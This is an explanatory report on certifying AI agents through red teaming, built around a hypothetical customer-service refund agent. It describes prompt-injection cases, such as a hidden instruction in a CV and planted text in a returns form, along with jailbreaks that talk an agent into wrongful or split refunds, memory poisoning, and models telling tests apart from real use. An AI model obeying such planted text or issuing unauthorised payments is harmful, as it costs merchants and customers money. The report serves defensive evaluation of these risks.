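# Red teaming of AI products for enterprise certification: scope, representative configuration and what it can establish

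## What is tested and what is certified

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products now pay outside specialists to attack those products, and show business customers a certificate based partly on the results. This combines the older practices of red teaming and certification. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or break its rules to find weaknesses. Certification means that a third party states that something meets specified criteria. One example is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that dates from 2025 and pairs an audit with recurring red teaming.

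Suppose a retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders, looks up customers' records and pays refunds without staff involvement. Before signing, the retailer asks the seller for proof that the agent is safe. A well-prepared seller might send a certificate for the way it manages AI, an accountant's report on its security controls, test results published by the developer of the underlying model, and a report from a firm that spent some weeks trying to trick the agent into paying refunds it shouldn't. All four documents may be accurate, but only the red-team report concerns the agent that the retailer will connect to its payment system. That report's value depends on whether the testers attacked an agent with the same sort of refund tool, limits and data as the retailer's.

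### The agent and the attacks on it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through tools that let it search a database, send an email or make a payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the word "system" for the larger assembly that joins one or more models to parts such as a user interface or a content filter. For agents, this assembly is larger still and is usually called the agentic system. It includes the model, prompts, data, memory, tools, permissions, safeguards and human approvals. In the retailer's case, it also includes the seller's written instructions to the model, the order database, the credentials the agent uses to access the payment service, and perhaps a rule that a supervisor approves any refund above $200. The particular settings of all these parts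 make up the product's configuration.

A safeguard is a technical control that blocks, limits or flags unwanted behaviour while the agent runs. Some safeguards are AI models that screen text for signs of an attack. Others are ordinary code, such as a payment service that rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, whatever the agent requests.

A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model ignore the limits set on it, as when a customer talks a refund agent out of its restrictions. In prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent, but hides instructions in content it will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows the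 instruction. A refund agent is vulnerable in a similar way wherever it reads text that strangers wrote, such as the comment box on a returns form.

Prompt injection works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between its developer's instructions and somebody else's data. Database software had a comparable problem for years, but programmers can completely separate code from data there, so the database engine can never run a customer's entry as a command. David C doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection so thoroughly, and advises designers to limit the damage instead, mainly with safeguards in ordinary code. If that is right, no honest tester can conclude that the refund agent is immune. Testing can still show how hard the attackers had to work and how much money they could have moved once they got through.

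Testers often reduce such findings to an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the system did what it should not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how this rate is calculated. A system *L* with configuration φ receives a prompt *P* and returns a response *R* = *L*(*P*; φ). A grader *J*, either a person or another model, marks the response 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The rate is the sum of these marks divided by the number of attacks, *n*.

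A difference in any of those symbols can make two rates differ. The rate depends on the configuration φ, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. It also depends on the grader. The buyer cares whether a response really broke the rules, which Chouldechova and colleagues treat as the verdict of an ideal judge that nobody has, and the actual grader is often a poor approximation of that judge. The rate also depends on *n*. If testers try 100 scenarios ten times each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 25 scenarios, the attack success rate is 3% per attempt and 25% per scenario. Both figures are correct, but a seller would presumably prefer to report the smaller one.

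For this reason, a buyer cannot rank two sellers by their rates alone. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mistake to judging one medical treatment by its three-year survival rate and another by its two-year survival rate. A larger sample would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers measure different things.

### Red teaming compared with other tests

Red teaming is easy to confuse with benchmarks, penetration tests and audits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines all four separately. The table applies those definitions to the refund agent, with the audit narrowed to a check of documents.

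| Method | What the tester does | Applied to the refund agent | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the results, to compare systems | Puts the same 500 customer enquiries to several agents | Attacks that nobody wrote into the set |
| Penetration test | Simulates cyberattacks on a computer system, network or application, with permission | Tries to steal the agent's payment credentials or break into the order database | Whether a customer can talk the agent into misusing access it rightly holds |
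| Audit of documents | Checks policies, settings and logs against a standard | Confirms that a refund limit exists and that someone approved it | Whether the limit holds when someone tries to get round it |
| Red teaming | Searches for inputs and situations that produce unwanted behaviour | Tries any wording or planted text that might win a forbidden refund | Attacks that this team did not think of or had no time for |

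In practice, the categories in the table overlap. An audit can include testing, and a red team that only replays known jailbreaks is in effect running a benchmark. Buyers meet this problem often enough that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has written criteria for choosing a red-teaming supplier. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the criteria list recycled jailbreak libraries and promises of complete coverage as warning signs. They also warn against suppliers who grade only what a model writes and never look at its tool calls. This matters a good deal for the retailer, because an agent could write a courteous refusal to the customer and still send the payment, and a grader who read only the chat would record a pass.

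*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises the same narrowness, arguing that the field has concentrated on flaws in individual models and neglected what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. Official definitions are too broad to settle what should be tested. The *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, and adds that the work often takes place in a controlled environment and together with the developers. An afternoon with a list of old jailbreaks could perhaps meet that description, and so could a month spent attacking a working copy of the product. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that without a shared definition, a testing requirement stays wide open to interpretation.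 It also describes red teaming as one phase of testing among several.

### Organisation, model and configured product

Every certificate applies to something specific, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020) calls the "object of conformity assessment" in ISO/IEC 17000. It can be a product, process, service, system, person or organisation, among other things. For the refund agent, the relevant candidates are the company that sells it, the model inside it, and the configured product.

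ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it governs the AI it develops, supplies or uses (ISO, 2023). The organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. ISO lists risk and impact assessment, data protection and continual improvement among the core components. To meet such requirements, the seller would identify wrongful refunds as a risk, make somebody responsible for it and review the arrangements regularly. These measures are useful, but an auditor can confirm they are in place without anyone trying to extract a wrongful refund. ISO itself describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation rather than to examine the details of specific applications.

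ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, requires each certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A separate scheme for certifying products may reuse the management certificate to avoid checking the same things twice, so evidence about the organisation can form part of the basis for a product certificate.

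SOC 2 also concerns the company, specifically the systems it uses to serve its customers. The *System and Organization Controls* page of AICPA, the American accountants' institute behind the scheme, presents SOC reports as a way to judge the risks of outsourcing. An independent accountant examines controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The result is an examination report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* entry points out, although sellers often display the two side by side. In the fuller version, type 2, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout a stated period, and describes the tests and their results.

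In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant asks whether controls gave reasonable assurance that the seller met its own service commitments and system requirements, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). If the seller never promised anything about prompt injection, the accountant has little to examine on that subject. The seller may also carve out its suppliers' services from the system description, and for an agent built on another company's model, those services could include the model. A clean report might show the retailer that only authorised engineers could change the refund agent's settings all year, but not what the agent does when a customer lies to it. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, places agent-specific risks of this kind outside the scope of SOC 2.

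Evidence about the model bears more directly on the agent's behaviour, and there is a serious case for starting with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, argues that improving a model benefits every product built on it, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Yet the paper also calls for assessments of particular deployments in high-risk settings, and its proposal excludes companies that only deploy other people's models. Tests of models may also miss dangerous capabilities before release because, Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

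Tools are the main reason a model's test results do not carry over to a product. According to David C, a prompt injection could potentially do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call. The same successful injection against the same model gets the attacker only an embarrassing paragraph if the model has no tools, but it gets the attacker money if the model has a refund tool. If the payment service caps each refund at $50, the attacker gets at most $50 a time. A product can therefore be far more dangerous than its model's test results suggest, or safer if strict limits surround a model that is easy to fool.

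The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind AIUC-1, takes the same view. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment is under appropriate control. AIUC makes its money from certifying agents, an interest it discloses in the response, but the point also follows from the refund example. It applies to certificates for finished products too. AIUC grants that a provider's certificate may inform a buyer's enquiries but does not by itself show that the buyer has set up the product properly. The seller's standard version and the retailer's installation may have different tools, data and limits.

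A buyer also learns little about a company from tests of its product. If an agent withstood a month of attacks in March, the retailer still has little idea how carefully the seller will handle a new version in June. A management system is meant to address that kind of question. Zeltser therefore advises buyers offered an AIUC-1 certificate to ask whether the seller also holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

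### Certification, attestation and assurance

ISO defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a review and a decision, that something has fulfilled specified requirements. Attestation is called a declaration when the seller makes it about its own product and a certification when a third party makes it. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or other assessment body is competent and impartial.

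Under this definition, a third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. The retailer's own tests would count as second-party work. If an outside firm acts on the seller's behalf and under the seller's control, ISO still classes its work as first-party. A red-team report that the seller commissioned and directed is therefore the seller's own evidence, however skilled its authors. ISO adds that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

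Assurance is an independent, evidence-based conclusion about whether controls are well designed and work in a given use. AIUC distinguishes it from certification, which ordinarily shows only that something meets specified criteria. Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" A certifier can verify that the refund agent has a transaction limit, as the standard requires. Validation would address whether $200 is a sensible limit for a shop whose average sale is $15, which depends on facts about the shop.

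*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer of the company's assumptions and checks more of its claims directly. This costs more, but the eventual aim is to rule out deception as well as honest error.

Buyers, insurers and auditors use these statements for different purposes. A buyer wants to avoid repeating the whole investigation, and may later want to show that it took reasonable care if the agent causes harm. Insurers need standardised data to price a risk, and some have excluded AI-related harm altogether because they lack it. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that rigorous audits would help with all of this, but the prediction is about a system of auditing that the paper proposes. Auditors reuse one another's work, as in the product schemes that draw on a management certificate.

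How much a reader can safely conclude from a statement depends on what the reader already knows. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* explains that accountants restrict a SOC 2 report to parties who understand the system and its risks, and that prospective customers qualify only if they have that knowledge. A badge on a seller's website reaches people without that knowledge. In either case, the buyer decides whether to go ahead. In AIUC's worked example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the institution that deploys the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

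Before the test, the retailer knew what the seller claimed about the agent, and it could have learned from public sources that prompt injection remains possible in any agent built on a language model. A pass adds to this knowledge only to the extent that an unsafe agent would probably have failed the same test. That depends on which configuration the testers attacked, how hard and how inventively they tried, what their grader counted as a failure, and whether bad results could have kept the seller from getting the certificate.

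## How test results lead to a certificate

Getting an AIUC-1 certificate typically takes a company four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised to assess agents against its standard. During those weeks, the company gathers documents and fixes weaknesses, AIUC tests the agent by attacking it, and an auditor compares the evidence with the standard. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

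### The steps and who carries them out

The process begins with scoping, in which the seller and the assessors agree which product, versions and surfaces (a website chat or a phone line, for instance) the certificate will cover. A company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, which Sigman describes as those that decide most on their own, see the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. Scoping also determines which requirements apply. AIUC bases this on the agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context, so rules about writing secure code would presumably not apply to an agent that only handles refunds.

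The assessors then do a gap assessment, comparing what the seller already has with the controls in the standard. A control is a policy or technical measure that a standard calls for and an auditor can check. The refund agent's seller might have a firm cap on payments but no written plan for telling customers when the agent has misinformed them. The seller then fills the gaps.

The two audit firms differ on who helps the seller prepare the agent. Sigman says AIUC's own staff carry out the gap assessment and work with the seller on the repairs. According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, the auditor identifies gaps while collecting evidence. In both accounts, an organisation helps prepare the agent it will later judge, which affects that organisation's independence.

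AIUC then runs the technical evaluation. According to Schellman (2026), it uses thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. The scenarios cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. If the tests expose a weakness, the seller fixes it before certification.

In the final audit, the auditor judges the test results, together with the legal, operational and technical evidence, against the standard. Sensiba (2026) includes production code, configuration and logs in this review, so the auditor should see more than policy documents. The auditor's report goes to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

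AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents and issues the certificates. The auditor is the only other organisation with a formal part in the assessment. One auditor, Sensiba, held provisional accreditation from the summer of 2026 and became fully accredited that November, after AIUC observed it auditing Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service.

### What the standard requires of the tests

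AIUC appended the release of 15 July 2026 to its response to the Financial Stability Board. That release has 51 active requirements, six of which call for third-party testing. The table summarizes these six and gives an invented example of a failure by the refund agent for each.

| Requirement | What the testers look for | A failure by the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Weakness to jailbreaks, prompt injection, manipulated wording and simulated malicious tool calls | It follows an instruction hidden in a returns form |
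| C010, harmful outputs | Distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception | It insults a customer who complains |
| C011, out-of-scope outputs | Replies on subjects outside the agent's job, such as politics or healthcare | It advises a customer on a medicine |
| C012, customer-defined risk | Other high-risk outputs listed in the risk taxonomy | It promises compensation that the shop never offers |
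| D002, hallucinations | False statements presented as fact | It invents a 90-day returns period |
| D004, tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope | It refunds an order that belongs to somebody else |

All six tests take place at least every three months. Five of the requirements state this interval directly and oblige the seller to appoint expert third parties. The sixth, B001, mentions third-party testing in its title, but its text requires only an adversarial testing programme. The quarterly interval appears in the more detailed list of controls beneath it.

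That list separates what a company should do from what it may do. The "should" items are nearly identical for C010, C011, C012, D002 and D004. The seller should appoint qualified assessors and keep records of their independence, have them test every quarter, and document the scope, results and repairs. The controls do not specify how many attacks to run, how skilled the attackers must be or whether they may adapt their attacks to the agent's defences, so two testers could satisfy D004 with very different amounts of effort. C010 is slightly more specific, as it suggests ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, as a benchmark.

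Much of the testing depends on the risk taxonomy, a list of possible harms with examples and severity levels. Requirement C001 makes the seller responsible for writing it, and the testers use it to set the scope of C011, C012, D002 and D004. This is reasonable up to a point, since the seller knows the product and the worst failure for a bank's agent differs from that for a shop's. But it also gives the seller some influence over how its own product is tested. If the refund agent's seller never lists unauthorised promises of compensation as a risk, the testers have no particular reason under C012 to look for them.

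Most of the other requirements rest on documents, settings and internal procedures. For F001 and F002, which concern cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer. Under A004, on trade secrets, the only "should" measure is guidance to users, and technical leak detection is a "may" measure. AIUC also describes some whole requirements as optional, including C007, on flagging risky outputs for human review, and C009, on letting people stop or redirect the agent. AIUC advises financial institutions to make sure that staff can pause an agent, and to test that they can. A buyer who wants that assurance should check whether the seller selected C009.

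Sensiba reports that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the release after July's would have been due in October 2026. Buyers therefore need to know which release a certificate refers to. AIUC recommends that assurance records identify the version of the criteria.

### Using AI to run and grade the tests

Few teams could write and read thousands of attacks by hand every three months, so testing on this scale usually depends on automation. Typically, one model writes an attack for a given scenario, sends it to the agent, reads the reply and tries again. A second model grades the transcript against a written rule, marking the attempt as a success or a failure. People may check some of the marks. The July text has no rule about any of this, including whether the grader may be a model or how often a person must check it.

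Grading errors can change the result considerably. Suppose that a share *p* of attacks really succeeds, the grader catches a share *s* of those successes, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the attacks that failed. The reported attack success rate is then

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 20 attacks out of 2,000 really succeed, *p* is 1%. A grader that catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures would flag 16 real successes and about 20 false ones, giving a measured rate of 1.8%. A person who reviewed the 36 flagged attempts could remove the false alarms, which would lower the rate to 0.8%. The four missed successes would still be among the 1,964 attempts marked harmless, and a reviewer who sampled 100 of those would usually find none of the four.

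Some failures are much easier to grade than others. A tester can use ordinary code to check whether the agent paid a forbidden refund, by comparing the payment records with the limit. Deciding whether a reply was angry takes judgement, and spotting an invented returns policy requires knowledge of the real one. AIUC advises financial institutions to favour records of what an agent did over the model's written account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took. Graders have the same reason to prefer tool-call records. AIUC-1 lists the tracking of tool calls in its "should" group, but its "may" group contains the log of the full chain of actions, including work passed to other agents and approvals by people.

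AIUC has warned regulators that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC used the same model to grade every agent, and that model regularly missed one type of failure, every certificate would have the same gap.

### Passing, failing and repairing

The July text sets no maximum attack success rate. It also has no common severity scale, no list of findings that would block a certificate and no rule for suspending one after a bad retest. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the requirements alone what an agent had to achieve to pass. AIUC may have such rules elsewhere, since it publishes separate pages on its evidence requirements, the certificate and recertification.

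The seller sets the severity grades for findings. C001 calls for grading suited to the organisation's own circumstances and risk tolerance, and under B001 a finding's severity helps determine how quickly the seller must fix it. A seller could reasonably class a wrongful $50 refund as minor, but a retailer that handles 100,000 orders a month might disagree, especially if the same trick worked every time.

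A failed test seems to lead to repair more often than to refusal. In Sensiba's description, the assessors identify vulnerabilities and the seller fixes them before certification, so the certificate describes the repaired agent. An agent that failed two attacks and one that failed 200 could receive the same certificate if both sellers fixed what the testers found. There is a good case for allowing repairs, because the purpose of red teaming is to find and fix weaknesses, and refusing sellers after one failure would encourage them to look for lenient testers.

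The evidence that a repair works depends on the retest. Suppose that the refund agent obeyed a hidden instruction in a returns form and the seller added a filter for that instruction. Repeating the original attack would show whether the filter blocks it, but not whether the agent obeys the same instruction in different words or in another language. The July controls require the seller to document repairs and track follow-up work. They do not require a retest before the certificate is issued, or new variants of the attack if there is a retest. The next quarterly round may catch a poor repair, but customers could have been using the agent for weeks by then.

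The buyer can ask for the missing information, using AIUC's advice to regulators as a guide. For high-risk uses, AIUC suggests that the evidence might include test conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations, findings with their severity, retests, exceptions and expiry dates. A seller that has been through the process should have much of this on file.

### An unauthorised refund, from risk to decision

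AIUC gives regulators a hypothetical example that links a risk to a decision. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within its assigned authority and limits.

The seller first shows how it has put the control in place. AIUC lists the settings that authorise and check tool calls (D003.1), limits on transactions or their frequency (D003.2) and records of tool calls (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is an optional, supplemental control. This matters to a retailer that relies on a supervisor to approve every refund above $200, because an agent could apparently meet the requirement without that step.

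The assessor then tests whether the controls work. Under D004.1, it tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and decide matters outside its scope. Suppose a tester, posing as a customer, persuades the refund agent to request $450 for an order worth $180, and the payment service rejects the request. AIUC's statement of the risk refers to an agent that *attempts* an unauthorised refund, so this looks like a failure. But D003 is meant to stop tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions, and by that measure the control worked. The acceptance criteria therefore have to specify, before the test begins, whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. It would be sensible to count both attempted and completed refunds, since attempts show how easily an attacker can steer the agent and completed refunds show how much money leaves the account.

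Now suppose that the tester asks for ten refunds of $45 on the same order and receives them all. Each payment is below the cap, so the cap doesn't block any of them. The seller then limits the total that the agent can refund on any order, and the tester tries again with new wording and a different order. Even if the attack now fails, a thief could still collect one small refund on each of many orders.

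In AIUC's example, the report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retest, remaining risk, conditions of approval and a threshold for monitoring. For the retailer, a condition might be that a member of staff handles new customers' refunds, and the threshold might be a doubling of daily refunds, which would trigger an alert. The retailer then decides for itself what to do about the remaining risk. The same evidence can support a certificate, but the certificate records only AIUC's decision about the standard.

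### Retests, changes and the yearly audit

After certification, testing continues every quarter and the auditor returns once a year. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry in a public register of security credentials, describes the same cycle of quarterly red teaming and annual reviews of operational, legal and technical controls. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to request evidence from the latest quarterly retest. A buyer who sees only a ten-month-old certificate could be missing the results of three later rounds.

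Agents can also change between rounds. AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its examples include a new model version, different instructions, another tool, a higher transaction limit and a new group of customers. If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope (the tasks, users, data, tools, actions and limits it is approved for), AIUC advises institutions to reconsider their approval before expanding use. For smaller changes, it generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts if somebody can show that the rest is unaffected.

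The July text handles changes mainly through the seller's own procedures. Requirement E004 requires the seller to decide which changes need formal approval and to name a person responsible for each. Examples include a new model, the removal of a safeguard and any change that raises or lowers performance on the seller's evaluations by 10%. C002 requires internal testing before the changed system is deployed. Neither requires the outside testers to return early. If the refund agent's seller switched models two weeks after a quarterly test, customers could use the new version for about eleven weeks before AIUC tested it.

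Retesting on a schedule is a compromise, because retesting after every edit to an agent's instructions would be expensive and many edits are harmless. But the seller decides which changes matter, and it has a commercial reason to release them quickly. A buyer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the seller to give notice of material changes.

### The joint offering with the accountants' institute

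In October 2026, AIUC and AICPA announced an assurance offering for AI agents that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because SOC 2 covers the seller's own controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent's behaviour. Some of the evidence also overlaps. Sensiba already promotes joint audits against AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 for this reason, and names governance and data security as the main areas in common.

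Buyers will still need to read the two parts separately. A type 2 SOC 2 report covers a past period, often many months, while a red-team result describes the agent as it was when the testers attacked it. The two may also cover different parts of the system, since a SOC 2 report can leave out the model's supplier. Adding a SOC 2 report also does not make the attacks on the agent harder or more realistic.

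### Assessing claims instead of requirements

AIUC-1 begins with a list of requirements that is broadly the same for every applicant. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's Principles Based Assurance, the assessor instead starts with a claim about the product, divides it into narrower claims, and judges whether the argument and evidence for each are good enough.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that no customer can obtain more than $200 without a supervisor's approval. This would depend on four narrower claims: the payment service enforces the cap, the agent has no other way to send money, a customer cannot split a large refund into small ones, and the agent cannot forge an approval. A red team could attack each of them. The ten refunds of $45 would disprove the third claim, and anyone reading the assessment could see that the main claim was false too.

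The method also allows assessors to record partial doubt. The FIOR assessment of November 2026, for example, covered 72 claims and recorded one area of doubt. A certificate that is simply issued or withheld cannot show such a result. The reader still needs to know what the doubt is about, because doubt about a payment cap would concern the retailer far more than doubt about how long the seller keeps its logs.

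Claims-based assessment also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the claims, and a seller might prefer ones that are easy to support. Assessments with different claims are hard to compare, whereas AIUC-1 certificates at least refer to the same list. AIUC's proposal to the Financial Stability Board falls between the two approaches. AIUC recommends that high-risk uses have a written conclusion stating the system assessed, the evidence, the limitations, the remaining risks and the changes that would require reassessment.

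### Official work on agent testing and auditors

So far, official standards have given AIUC-1 vocabulary and rules for auditors more than test methods. Requirement B001 suggests that sellers use NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems, and gives the 2023 edition as an example. AIUC cites the newer March 2025 edition in its response to the Financial Stability Board. The classification helps testers describe attacks consistently, but it does not set how many attacks an agent must withstand. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose public page it updated in April 2026.

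The closest ISO standard is ISO/IEC 42006, which is for bodies that certify AI management systems. It requires them to manage conflicts of interest, employ people with knowledge of AI and control any work they outsource. A certifier of agents could usefully follow the same rules, but they don't cover how to attack an agent in testing or when an agent should fail.

Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary, more demanding credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover, although a later governor's order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Audit reports must include the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and measures to remedy the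 problems found.

These rules apply to audits of controls needed to comply with state law. They therefore seem not to cover an AIUC-1 audit that a seller commissions only to satisfy its customers, and the retailer would have to ask for the same information itself.

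## What counts as a representative configuration

When a company sells a refund agent to 3,000 shops, each shop connects its own order database and payment service, adds its own returns policy and decides how much the agent may pay out unaided. If the seller offers three model versions, five refund limits, four levels of access to customer data, three approval rules and six optional tools, there are 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 11,520 possible configurations, even without counting differences in the shops' own instructions. At 5,000 attacks per configuration, testing them all would take almost 58 million attacks a quarter.

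Testers attack one or a few configurations, and the seller offers the results as evidence about the rest. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its testers used "a representative enterprise configuration". A configuration can represent others in two senses, and test results can differ greatly depending on which sense is used to choose it.

Let *r*(φ) be the attack success rate under configuration φ, and *w*(φ) the share of customers who use that configuration. The average rate across all customers is

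Σ *w*(φ) *r*(φ).

A configuration could be representative because its rate is close to this average, or because it is at least as weak as all the others, so that no customer fares worse than the test suggests. An insurer covering every shop would care mainly about the average, weighted by how much each shop could lose. A single shop cares about its own rate and, if nobody has measured that, about the worst case.

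Suppose 70% of shops use a configuration with a rate of 1%, 20% use one with a rate of 4%, and 10% use one with a rate of 20%. The average across shops is 3.5%, but no shop has that rate. A test of the most common configuration would give 1%, which is a twentieth of the rate at shops in the last group.

### What testers have to fix first

Before testing begins, someone has to write down what the testers will attack. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, lists what an assessment of an agent may need to include. The table below draws on that list, and the refund examples are invented.

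| Part | What to record | How a difference could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier, exact version, fine-tuning and safety settings | A newer version obeys planted instructions more often, or less |
| Prompts | The seller's instructions and the shop's additions | A shop adds "keep the customer happy" and the agent gives way sooner |
| Data sources | Everything the agent reads, and who can write to it | A returns form lets strangers plant text |
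| Tools | Each tool, its limits and the systems it reaches | An email tool gives stolen data a way out |
| Identities and permissions | The accounts the agent uses and what each one opens | One shared account opens every customer's orders |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between conversations, and what it held at the start | A false note planted on Monday wins a refund on Friday |
| Approvals | Which actions need a person, and what that person sees | The supervisor sees the amount but not the reason |
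| Safeguards | Filters, caps and thresholds, and whether each is on | A shop turns off a filter because it slows replies |
| Environment | The live service or a copy, and the outside services connected to it | A practice payment service accepts requests that the real one rejects |

Some parts of the configuration are harder to hold constant than they look. Model suppliers often offer a name that always points to their newest version, and if a seller's software uses that name, the model could change partway through the test. Testers also have to decide whether to clear the product's memory after each conversation. Clearing it makes every attempt a separate trial. Keeping it lets them build up an attack over several conversations, but the attempts then influence one another, so 400 attempts no longer count as 400 separate trials.

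Approval steps are hard to represent in a test because they depend on a person. If a stand-in supervisor rejects every suspicious refund, the test measures the agent together with an ideal supervisor, but the shop's real supervisor may be approving 200 refunds a day and reading few of them carefully. Testers can at least separate the agent's failures from the supervisor's by reporting how many bad requests reached the supervisor.

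Sigman describes AIUC's technical evaluation as a test of how the system performs in production. A live system has the real settings, but testers can't reasonably empty a shop's account or read its customers' records, so some attacks probably need test accounts or a copy of the service. The copy is useful only if its limits match those of the live system.

The red team also has to test the parts together. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can be tricked into emailing the records to a stranger. Separate tests of the two tools would miss this, because an agent that can read the records but contact nobody, or send email but read nothing confidential, has no obvious way to leak them to an outsider.

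### Default, common, hardened or permissive

Once the parts are listed, the testers have to choose a value for each. They have at least four plausible choices, and a pass means something different under each.

The shipped default, with every setting unchanged, is the easiest configuration to identify. A pass in this configuration supports a claim about customers who change nothing, which might be most customers of an ordinary program. But an agent may ship with very little connected to it. A refund agent without a payment service cannot issue a wrongful refund, however badly its model behaves, so a pass would mislead every shop that has connected one and uses the agent.

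A seller that hosts the agent can look up the most common configuration in its own records. A pass on that configuration is useful to a typical shop but misleads customers with unusual needs, who may be the largest or the most exposed. A seller can also get the most common configuration wrong by choosing the most popular value of each setting separately. For example, three shops might each choose from three optional powers: paying refunds, sending email and reading a customer's full history. One shop switches on refunds and email, another refunds and history, and the third email and history. Each power is on in two of the three shops, but no shop has all three on, so the testers would attack a riskier agent than any customer has. If each shop had switched on a different single power, the same method would produce an agent with none of them.

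Many sellers publish recommended security settings, often called a hardened configuration. A pass with these settings supports the claim that customers who use them can run the product safely against attacks like those tested. It misleads customers who don't use them, including some who can't in practice. For example, if the settings send every refund to a supervisor, a shop that bought the agent to save supervisors' time will probably change them within a week. Buyers should therefore ask what share of customers use the recommended settings.

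A pass is strongest when the product is tested in the most permissive configuration the seller allows. If every other setting only removes powers or adds limits, an attack that fails in this configuration should usually fail in the others, but not always. An agent that cannot pay refunds, for example, might offer gift cards instead, and the seller may not have capped those. A failure in the most permissive configuration, however, can overstate the risk to a careful customer who would never choose those settings. If customers can connect tools they built themselves, there is no most permissive configuration to test.

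It is not always obvious which of two configurations is more permissive. The exposure indicators that AIUC suggests for financial institutions would help compare them. They include the number and type of financial actions an agent can start, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, the volume and sensitivity of the records it can read, the outside parties it can contact, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. If one configuration exposes more money and the other more data, a seller would need to test both.

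A seller that can afford only two tests would, I think, be most informative by hardening one and opening up the other.

 The gap between the two results would show how far the product's safety depends on its customers' choices.

### One refund agent in three shops

This example shows which test results still apply when the customer changes. A stationery shop, an electronics retailer and a ticket agency buy the same refund agent. All three use the same model, returns form and basic instructions from the seller, but they differ in three settings.

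| Setting | Stationery shop | Electronics retailer | Ticket agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The agent recommends refunds but cannot pay them | The value of the order | $2,000 |
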